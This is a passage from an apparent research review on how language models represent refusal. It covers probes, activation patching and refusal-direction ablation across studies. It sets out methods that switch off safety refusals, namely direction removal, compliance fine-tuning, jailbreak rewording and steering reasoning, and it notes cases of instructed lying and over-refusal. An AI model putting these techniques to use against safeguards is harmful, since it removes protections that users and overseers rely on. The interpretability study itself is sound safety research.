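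Removing the safeguards does not always raise a model's score. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the released model 0.40. On a test of how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspects that weaknesses such as overoptimistic plans and poor estimates are somewhat worse in that version, which modestly lowers the company's confidence in the results. A helpful-only model is therefore an imperfect substitute for the released model with refusal removed. The two differ in training, and Anthropic's helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot.

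Even so, comparing the two versions can show whether refusals are hiding an ability, which neither version's results can show alone. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused to run a harmful influence campaign, a result compatible with any level of ability. The helpful-only version attempted the task but fell well short of running such a campaign autonomously, so in this case the refusals were not hiding that ability.

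### What replies alone leave open

All of this evidence is limited because a model's replies can't show whether it knows the answer to a question that it refuses in every form anyone tries. Casademunt and colleagues largely excluded such questions from their test, and training may have affected models' knowledge of these answers most.

Rewording a question or fine-tuning the model may make a fact easier to retrieve as well as making refusal less likely. Multiple-choice options let the model recognize an answer instead of recalling it, a question in another language may retrieve the fact through a different process, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A correct answer therefore does not show how much was due to easier retrieval and how much to reduced refusal.

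Even in the clearest cases, the correct answer comes from a run in which the model did not refuse. When Llama declines an open-ended question, retrieval and refusal might run side by side, so that the model retrieves the answer but withholds it, or refusal might prevent retrieval from starting. Either would produce the same replies in both formats. The tuned-lens curves cannot distinguish them, because in the open-ended runs they track the word "I" rather than the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look for the answer in the model's activations while it is refusing.

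## Reading the withheld answer inside a refusing model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, looked for the answer inside a model at the point where it refuses, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They gave it questions with two options, A and B, and wrote two prompts for each question. One told the model to reply with the correct letter, and the other told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output a fixed refusal word. Both prompts had the same question, option order and number of tokens, so every activation in one run had a counterpart in the other.

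The researchers trained a linear probe to read the correct letter from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which is where the model produces the first token of its reply. They trained it on three-quarters of the prompts, tested it on the rest, and scored it in bits:

information recovered = H(T) − average of [−log₂ g(T | h)]

Here T is the correct letter, h is the activation, and g(T | h) is the probability the probe gives to the correct letter. H(T) is the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at the activation, which is one bit when A and B are equally common. The probe recovered 1.000 bits from the refusing run, so it was right and practically certain on every test prompt, even though the model never gave the answer in its replies.

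The model seems to work out an answer and then withhold it. Because a probe shows only that the information is present, the researchers also tested what the activations cause.

### Copying activations between the two runs

Copying activations from the answering run into the refusing run (activation patching) tests whether the model then gives the answer, and copying them the other way tests whether it starts to refuse. Liu and colleagues first copied activations at only the last position, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model scored the correct letter above the wrong one. The unpatched refusing run did so 50% of the time, which is chance. With activations from the answering run patched in at layers 16 to 26, it did so 100% of the time. The reverse patch lowered the answering run from 100% to 50%.

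The researchers treat the gap between 1.00 and 0.50 as evidence that one position can release an answer but cannot restore suppression. The 0.50 does not support this very well, because it is also the refusing run's own score. On this measure the reverse patch had already made the answering run look like the refusing one. The replies are more informative:

| Direction of the patch | Positions copied | Layer | Replies with the answer | Replies with a refusal |
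|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering into refusing | last | 22 or 26 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Answering into refusing | last three | 16 or 22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusing into answering | last | 16 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Refusing into answering | last | 26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusing into answering | last two | 16 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Refusing into answering | last three | 16 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Refusing into answering | last four | 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

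A reply counted as both an answer and a refusal if it began with the correct letter and contained a word such as "sorry" or "cannot". Half the replies after the one-position release met both conditions.

Copying just one position at layer 26 stopped the answers completely, so suppressing an answer is not always harder than releasing it. One position never produced a refusal, but three produced refusals 84% of the time at layer 16 and 17% of the time at layer 22. Adding a fourth position at layer 16 eliminated the refusals, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this reversal. The last three positions hold the formatting that opens the model's turn, not the words of the instruction, and nobody knows what information the model gathers there. Copying a single attention head at these positions changed nothing, so the effect does not seem to depend on one small component.

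One possible explanation is that an answer takes a single token while a refusal may take several, and each later token also depends on the rest of the prompt, which still contains the instruction to answer. Length alone cannot be the reason, because in another experiment the overriding instruction was to write a whole sentence beginning with the wrong letter, and a one-position patch restored that sentence every time.

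### Is the asymmetry specific to refusal?

Liu and colleagues tested whether any instruction that overrides the normal answer would produce the same pattern by replacing the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. One position now switched Qwen2.5-7B completely in both directions, and the result in Llama-3.1-8B was nearly as symmetric.

This control is incomplete because the wrong letter is still one of the two options, unlike a refusal. The researchers also told the model to reply with "C", "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP". Patching one position made the model give the correct answer every time, but they don't report the reverse patch. If that patch also failed to restore "PASS", the asymmetry would come from answering outside the A/B format and have little to do with refusal.

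The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Gemma 4 models. Patching one position released the answer in every reply, while the reverse patch produced refusals in at most 17% of replies. In the larger models of the Qwen family, which the researchers studied most, the patch could put the correct letter ahead of the wrong one but did not change the replies. The claim that releasing an answer takes only one position therefore does not hold for the replies of these two models, which have 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

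### A shared direction that is not a reliable switch

The researchers then asked whether one direction could turn refusal on and off. They averaged the difference between the refusing and answering activations over 256 pairs of prompts. Depending on the layer, 84% to 89% of the difference lay along this average direction. A large shared component is unsurprising, because every pair differed by much the same instruction.

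When the direction was added to the answering run at layer 16, a strength of 0.5 cut answers from 100% to 0%, but refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2, twice the average difference between the runs. At strengths in between, the model often gave neither an answer nor a clear refusal. Removing the direction from the refusing run worked better. At the best settings, it ended refusals in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. It also restored the correct answer every time in all of them except Mistral, where it did so half the time. Neither edit had any effect in the two larger Qwen models, although the direction accounted for a similar share of the difference between the runs (72% to 91%).

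The removal result is better evidence than the release patch that the refusing run has the answer. The release patch copies activations from a run that is about to output the correct letter, so it may just copy the letter too. Removing the average direction cannot supply the letter, because the correct answer is A for about half the questions and B for the rest. If the model gives the right letter after this direction is removed, the letter must come from the refusing run. The answer might not have been at the last token yet, since later layers could still retrieve it from earlier in the prompt.

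This is still a one-way dissociation, because nothing in the experiment removes the answer and leaves refusal intact.

### What a successful probe proves

A probe can learn things from its training data that have little to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how large this effect can be in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them.

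| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's score on the real labels and its score on random labels selectivity. The random labels have to test for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, includes a control that gives every position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, because a probe might succeed by recognising the position.

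Liu and colleagues report no control in which each question is assigned a random letter, which would have tested whether the probe could succeed by recognising questions from its training data. Their 256 pairs for the direction analysis came from only 114 distinct questions, combined with different wordings of the instruction. If the probe's data was built the same way, the same question could appear in both the training and the test prompts. The removal experiment suggests that the answer is available, but it does not show that the probe got its perfect score by reading that answer.

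Another control is to test the probe on questions the model cannot answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, did this with eight models instructed to answer contrary to what they knew. The probe uses the activation at the end of each of the four options, and its direction is the average difference between correct and wrong options. For a new question, it picks the option furthest along that direction. It found the correct answer 70% to 87% of the time when the model knew it and 28% to 40% of the time when the model did not, compared with 25% for guessing. Clues in the wording of the options cannot easily explain this gap.

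Dingeto also found a probe that scored 0.985 at identifying the true answer from two options, but it did so by detecting the lie the model was about to tell and selecting the other option. When trained on honest replies and tested on deceptive ones, it fell to chance. Liu and colleagues' probe could not have worked this way, because their model was about to output a refusal word rather than the wrong letter.

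### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a well-controlled probe may detect information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. In 2020, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* found that activations in earlier language systems can encode linguistic properties that the task does not need.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe reads also affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many separate features. They ranked the features by how heavily the probe relied on them, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "true" and "false" depended on them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only 11% to 14%. Ablating features near the top of both lists changed up to 27% of the model's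 answers. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. Most of what this probe read was therefore a poor predictor of what would change the model's answers, though some of it did matter.

Dingeto's results are similarly mixed. Adding the recognition direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model can evidently use this signal, but an ablation did not show that it relies on the signal.

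### Knowledge that models do not express even without refusing

A model can also fail to give an answer it seems to know when refusal is not involved at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

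The score for each answer can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than every output-based score, the model has *hidden knowledge*. In one example, the question is who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

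Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first once the researchers added it to the list. This is recognition rather than recall, because the correct answer is already in the model's input when the probe reads its activations.

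These results mean that finding an unexpressed answer in a refusing model does not show that refusal is suppressing it. Liu and colleagues' design addresses this problem well. Their model answered every question correctly when the prompt asked it to, so it had no general difficulty producing those answers.

How much of this knowledge is hidden is also in dispute. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It said "yes" every time, so it was right on exactly half. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.887 on the same measure. The model ranked the conclusions fairly well, but its bias towards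 "yes" was so strong that it never answered "no". Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so a constant lean towards "yes" would not create their gap. A constant lean could matter more for Liu and colleagues. Their refusing model scored the correct letter higher half the time, which would also happen if it scored A higher on every question. Its output scores might still contain the answer, which could then be read without a probe.

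Simple baselines can also account for much of a probe's success. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over the prompt alone, but improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or confabulate by 7.4 points over the prompt's wording.

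### Recalling an answer or working it out

The withheld answer in Liu and colleagues' experiment may not be stored knowledge. They say little about their questions, and the model might solve some of them by reasoning from the prompt, where both options were always visible. They also put the instruction to refuse after the question. In these models an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the two runs are identical until the instruction begins. The model could do much of the computation needed to answer before it reached the instruction to refuse.

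Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, come closer to testing recall. They studied questions that three open models normally refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given country or occupation. They obtained the models' answers by bypassing the refusals, then trained probes to predict those answers from a neutral sentence that named only the country or occupation. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlations between the probes' predictions and the model's answers were around 0.7 for most questions, and some were above 0.9. The sentence contained neither the question nor any answer options, so the information the probes used had to come from the model's weights.

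Probes trained on the models before they learned to refuse sometimes worked on the later versions too, which suggests that the training left some of the information where it was. The probes' predictions also correlated with the models' choices when the researchers asked them to compare two occupations, with correlations above 0.7 for two of the attributes. This is some evidence that the models use the information the probes detect, although a correlation cannot show that they do.

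Many of these answers are not facts. Shrivastava and Holtzman do not claim that the values are true, and some of the quantities are ill-defined. A probe could also predict a model's guess about a country from general information, such as the country's wealth. The researchers recorded the activations when the models were not refusing, so the study shows that related information survives refusal training, but not that the model retrieves it during a refusal.

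### Refusing on instruction and refusing from training

The model in the A/B experiment was in a sense complying when it refused, because the prompt told it to output a refusal word. A safety refusal may work differently, because it requires the model to judge for itself that a request is harmful.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran a weaker test on free-form harmful requests for speeches, online threads and blog posts. They kept 66 of 108 candidate pairs that gave a stable contrast between answering and refusing, and dropped emails and articles because the refusals were too inconsistent.

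| Layer | Substantive harmful answer after the release patch | Refusal after the reverse patch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 45% |
| 22 | 62% | 2% |
| 26 | 59% | 0% |

A larger set of 283 pairs, nearly all of them speeches, gave similar figures. The asymmetry extends to some safety refusals, but it is much weaker at layer 16 than the A/B results suggest. The test is also weak evidence about stored knowledge, because a speech has no single correct answer to look for and the release patch again copies activations from a run that was already answering. In a separate test on public harmful prompts, a linear probe identified which of ten categories of harm a request belonged to about half the time, even though the model refused 99% of the requests. The model's activations therefore carry information about the kind of request, but this result does not show that the model has worked out the answer.

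Editing more positions can restore a trained refusal in at least some cases. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examines 13 selected prompts that a model answered even though it refused a more direct version with the same meaning. Adding the difference between the model's internal states for the two versions at the last 21 positions of the prompt restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. This fits the finding that refusal depends on several positions, but does not show that it needs as many as 21.

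A model may also refuse before it retrieves anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to deny knowing a secret. The models could refuse direct questions without retrieving the secret internally, so traces of it appeared in only a fraction of replies. If a probe finds no answer in a refusing model, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

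## Switching refusal off: what happens to knowledge and to the judgement of harm

Researchers can also test whether refusal and knowledge depend on each other by switching refusal off and then checking what knowledge the model retains. If the two share components, disabling refusal should cause some loss of knowledge. Nearly all of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing by removing one direction from their activations.

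### One direction in 13 models

The 13 open models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Before the edit they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and afterwards they refused far fewer. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

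The model's refusal gave danger as the reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In that case, removing it might stop refusals by leaving the model unable to recognise harm.

The edit was also less complete in some models than the title suggests. After the edit, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% of 159 test requests when run without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but to only 4% when run with it. Evidently, something other than the removed direction could still prevent harmful answers.

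### Several directions with much the same effect

Later work found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some came from requests about crime or hate speech, and others from incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

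Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The evidence for a single knob is weaker than it looks, because at the strengths they report, most directions pushed both refusal rates above 90%, which leaves little room for differences between directions to show. Overlap between the directions could also explain much of the effect. Adding a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the safety direction moves an activation along the safety direction by half the vector's length, so adding enough of it also adds a large component along the safety direction.

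The directions did produce different wording. Those from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human, while those from incomplete questions led to short statements of confusion.

Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. According to Joad and colleagues, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the other kinds of request. This is one reason to treat abstention for lack of knowledge separately from safety refusal. On a pooled test, removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds ended 87% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama-3-8B, whereas removing the safety direction alone ended 12.5%, 2% and 14%. The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the near-total loss of safety refusals, unless the pool contained few safety prompts.

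Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a few features that all 11 kinds of refusal share and many that are specific to one or a few kinds. Ablations of Gemma-2-9B in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* show that the specific features can be selective. Removing those tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Removing those tied to questions about the model cut refusals of such questions to 35% and refusals of harmful prompts only to 95%.

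This is a double dissociation within refusal, but it rests on 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, and one half of it is mostly a change in how the model declines to answer. On questions about the model, an AI judge found that formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%, but the model disclosed hardly anything more than before.

The same researchers added the harmful-content direction while the model was refusing questions about itself. The model mostly kept refusing, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate never exceeded 2.2. The direction that Arditi and colleagues identified is therefore probably a mixture of a component that many refusals share and others that reflect the kind of request and the language of the reply. If removing the direction has a side effect, only part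 of the mixture may be responsible.

### Knowledge scores with refusal switched off

Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on four standard benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after the edit for the largest model in each family.

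| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three columns show small changes in both directions, but TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. The researchers point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse. The edited models might have lost some knowledge of those subjects, or they might have become more likely to repeat falsehoods they could still recognise, and the scores don't show which.

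In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) measured six models' accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions with no edit, with the refusal direction removed, and with a random direction removed. The earlier tests lacked the random-direction control. The table gives each model's accuracy without an edit in percent and the change after each edit in percentage points.

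| Model | Accuracy with no edit | Change without the refusal direction | Change without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Five of the six models changed by less than one point. Qwen3-32B fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, a net loss of 21 questions, while the random edit left it at 74.8%, so the refusal edit may have done a little real damage. If the edit had changed 100 answers between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 10, so a loss of 21 would be borderline evidence of damage.

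These scores are good evidence that removing refusal does not severely damage a model, but they can miss smaller losses. In Gemma-3-12B, the researchers could not find a clean refusal direction, and they think the edit also removed a substantial part of the model's ordinary behaviour, yet its MMLU score rose by 0.1. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose by only 11 points, so its stable MMLU score is weak evidence about what happens when refusal is gone.

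Another part of the study shows that a model's answers can change substantially while its MMLU score barely moves. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, let the model continue it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Qwen3-14B said it had intended its ordinary replies 42 points more often than these forced ones. Removing either the refusal direction or a random direction almost eliminated this gap but changed MMLU by less than one point.

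The main limitation is that most MMLU questions are ones the unedited model would have answered anyway. If 2% of the questions concerned refused subjects and the edit destroyed everything the model knew about them, accuracy on those questions would fall from about 70% to the 25% expected from guessing. The total score would fall by only 0.9 points, which would not stand out in either table. A general-knowledge score therefore cannot show that the refused knowledge is intact.

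The WMDP experiment in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* comes closest to a direct test. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed the probability of the correct letter. The evidence about the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B is weak, so the test relies on a single model.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The knowledge a safety refusal most obviously needs is that the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent this knowledge separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction, by which point the model has processed the whole request, and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow, just before the reply begins. When they left out the formatting tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from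 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models, which suggested that refusal depends partly on processing at those tokens.

Harm and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are the mistakes, meaning harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations for correctly refused harmful requests and for correctly accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by which average it was closer to:

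s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

A positive score means the activation h is nearer to those of the refused harmful requests. At the end of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that it refused had negative ones, so the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

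Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and adding the refusal direction up to 100%, so refusal rates alone could not have distinguished the two.

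Their solution was the reply-inversion task. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful would normally decline it, but here the same judgement leads to an affirmative answer. These are the main results for Qwen2:

| Request | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
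| Harmless | none | "No" |
| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | stays at "No" |
| Harmful | none | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | subtract the refusal direction | stays at "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's stated judgement, while the refusal direction seems to favour a negative reply whatever the question. Two of the rows are less informative than they look, because an answer that is already "No" can't move further towards "No". Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if it mainly controls whether the reply is affirmative or negative.

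Attempts to repeat the experiment in other models have given mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% in a first run, but none in a second run that matched the size of the edit to a random control.

### Training a model to accept harmful requests

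Zhao and colleagues also trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their score for harm, measured at the end of the user's instruction and averaged over layers, hardly changed. The training therefore reduced refusal with little effect on whether the models registered a request as harmful, which is a one-way dissociation.

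However, the researchers report a similar result for the refusal score, which they measured at the end of the formatting tokens. If the models complied while that score also stayed about the same, the training may have acted at a later point, after both harm and refusal had registered. The experiment would still show that a model can comply while still registering harm, but it would be weak evidence that harm and refusal are separate.

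Not all failures to refuse leave the recognition of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector and tried it on harmful requests that the models had accepted without any special training. It flagged 94% of them in Llama-2, but only 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. Llama-3 and Qwen2 may have accepted many of these requests because they did not recognise them as harmful, although the detector's threshold of zero may also have been a poor choice. The detector did better on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, marking 79% to 100% of them as harmless.

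Jailbreak prompts also differ in which score they change. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harm score negative, as though the model now classed the request as harmless. Other methods mainly lowered the refusal score and often left the harm score high.

### Where removing refusal damages judgement

Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal uses the same information as moral judgement. In Ai2's open model OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, and stronger edits lowered it more. Removing random directions left it at about 0.75.

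This is the clearest case against a clean separation. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that the same model's MMLU score rose by half a point after refusal ablation. The two studies computed their directions differently, so the edits were not identical, but the comparison suggests that a model can keep its general knowledge and still lose some of its ability to judge right and wrong.

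To find out why the models differ, Reblitz-Richardson paired similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements and swapped part of the activations between them. The swap covered only the first k directions of a space built from moral stories, fables and ethical scenarios. The table shows how much of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced in OLMo-3, over 42 pairs.

| Directions swapped (k) | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
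|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement keeps changing as the swap includes more moral content, while the effect on refusal levels off at about a quarter. Swapping a single harm direction had a similar effect on refusal (0.33). Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and on other information outside the moral space. But with only 42 pairs, a confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so there may be no real difference.

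In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the swap at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, and a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. If the model's refusals draw on much of the same moral information as its judgements, removing refusal could plausibly harm judgement.

A low cosine between two directions does not guarantee that removing one will leave the other ability intact. The directions for refusing and for making a moral judgement were nearly at right angles in both models, with a cosine of 0.08 in Llama and 0.10 in OLMo-3, but removing the refusal direction impaired moral judgement only in Llama. The cosine of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal needs the same caution.

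OLMo-3 may also be an easy case. It refused only a quarter of the requests before the edit, so there was less refusal to remove. One of the measures that stayed intact, a probe for moral content, scored 100% in every version of the model, so it was unlikely to reveal a small loss.

### Whether suppressing refusal gives good answers

A model that stops refusing still has to produce a good reply. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Risk and Refusal*, using posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusing can be the wrong response to these posts, because the person is expressing distress and has not asked for anything harmful.

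The researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and removed it from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge checked each reply against 29 possible faults, including ignoring the person's distress and giving inaccurate information. The table shows percentages of replies to posts from a Reddit support community. The researchers deliberately included many posts that the models had refused, so the refusal rates are higher than usual.

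| Model and condition | Refuses or deflects | Names the risk | Has at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unchanged | 35.3 | 49.8 | 44.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction removed | 18.6 | 38.4 | 71.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, guidance from clinicians | 1.7 | 100.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 34.0 | 73.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction removed | 0.3 | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, guidance from clinicians | 0.5 | 100.0 | 2.8 |

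Removing the direction reduced refusals, so a mechanism for declining harmful requests also contributes to the refusal of people seeking support. But faults in the replies became more common in five of six comparisons across the two models and three collections of posts, and stayed level in the sixth. Part of the increase may be because longer, more engaged replies have more chances to contain an error. That cannot easily explain why the replies mentioned the risk of suicide less often in all six comparisons.

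Guidance written with clinicians improved the replies much more. In the Reddit test, the models also received labels for each post's themes, but in the wider evaluation of eight models, the guidance achieved most of its benefit without the labels. Both models could therefore write far better replies than they normally did, but removing refusal was not enough to make them do so.

Goel and colleagues then put back the part of the refusal direction that the guidance had suppressed in Phi-4-mini. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the share of faulty replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. The guidance had evidently changed more than the tendency to refuse. Researchers who use refusal ablation to measure what a model can do may therefore underestimate its ability when the edited model answers poorly.

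### Where refusal sits in the network

Most studies find the refusal direction between the middle layers and the start of the last third. Goel and colleagues used layer 16 of 32 in Phi-4-mini and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Joad and colleagues used layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Edits work well at these layers, but the model may make the decision to refuse at other layers. Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping out harmful content reliably weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B below layer 15 but not at layer 16, so the decision may already be hard to reverse by layer 16. In OLMo-3, the same swap still worked at the corresponding stage.

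The training method also affects where the refusal direction is largest. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three methods in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, and with ORPO, a preference method, the refusal direction was largest at layers 22–27 in Llama and 22–30 in Qwen. With the third method, Ra-SFT, it grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Giving a single layer as the location of refusal would therefore be misleading, even for one model.

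The evidence about token position is more consistent. Refusal is easiest to find in the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Zhao and colleagues found it there, and Liu and colleagues could restore it there in patching experiments. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use at these tokens, a number that falls when a few directions carry most of the variation. It was between 9 and 15 in four models, and three of these also had a measurement at ordinary content tokens, where it was more than 33. Many components contribute to this low-dimensional signal. In OLMo-3, the most influential attention head accounted for about 12% of the heads' measured effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

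In models that reason in writing before they answer, the decision whether to refuse may not be final at that position. Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with a supplied argument that the request was either harmful or acceptable. The model switched from answering to refusing in all 7 cases when the argument was that the request was harmful, and from refusing to answering in 6 of 10 when the argument was that it was acceptable.

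Control of refusal by a direction does not depend on attention either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Mamba, a type of language model that carries information between tokens without attention heads. The paper used a rotation to map a transformer's refusal direction into Mamba's activations, where the direction still controlled refusal.

### When refusal appears during training

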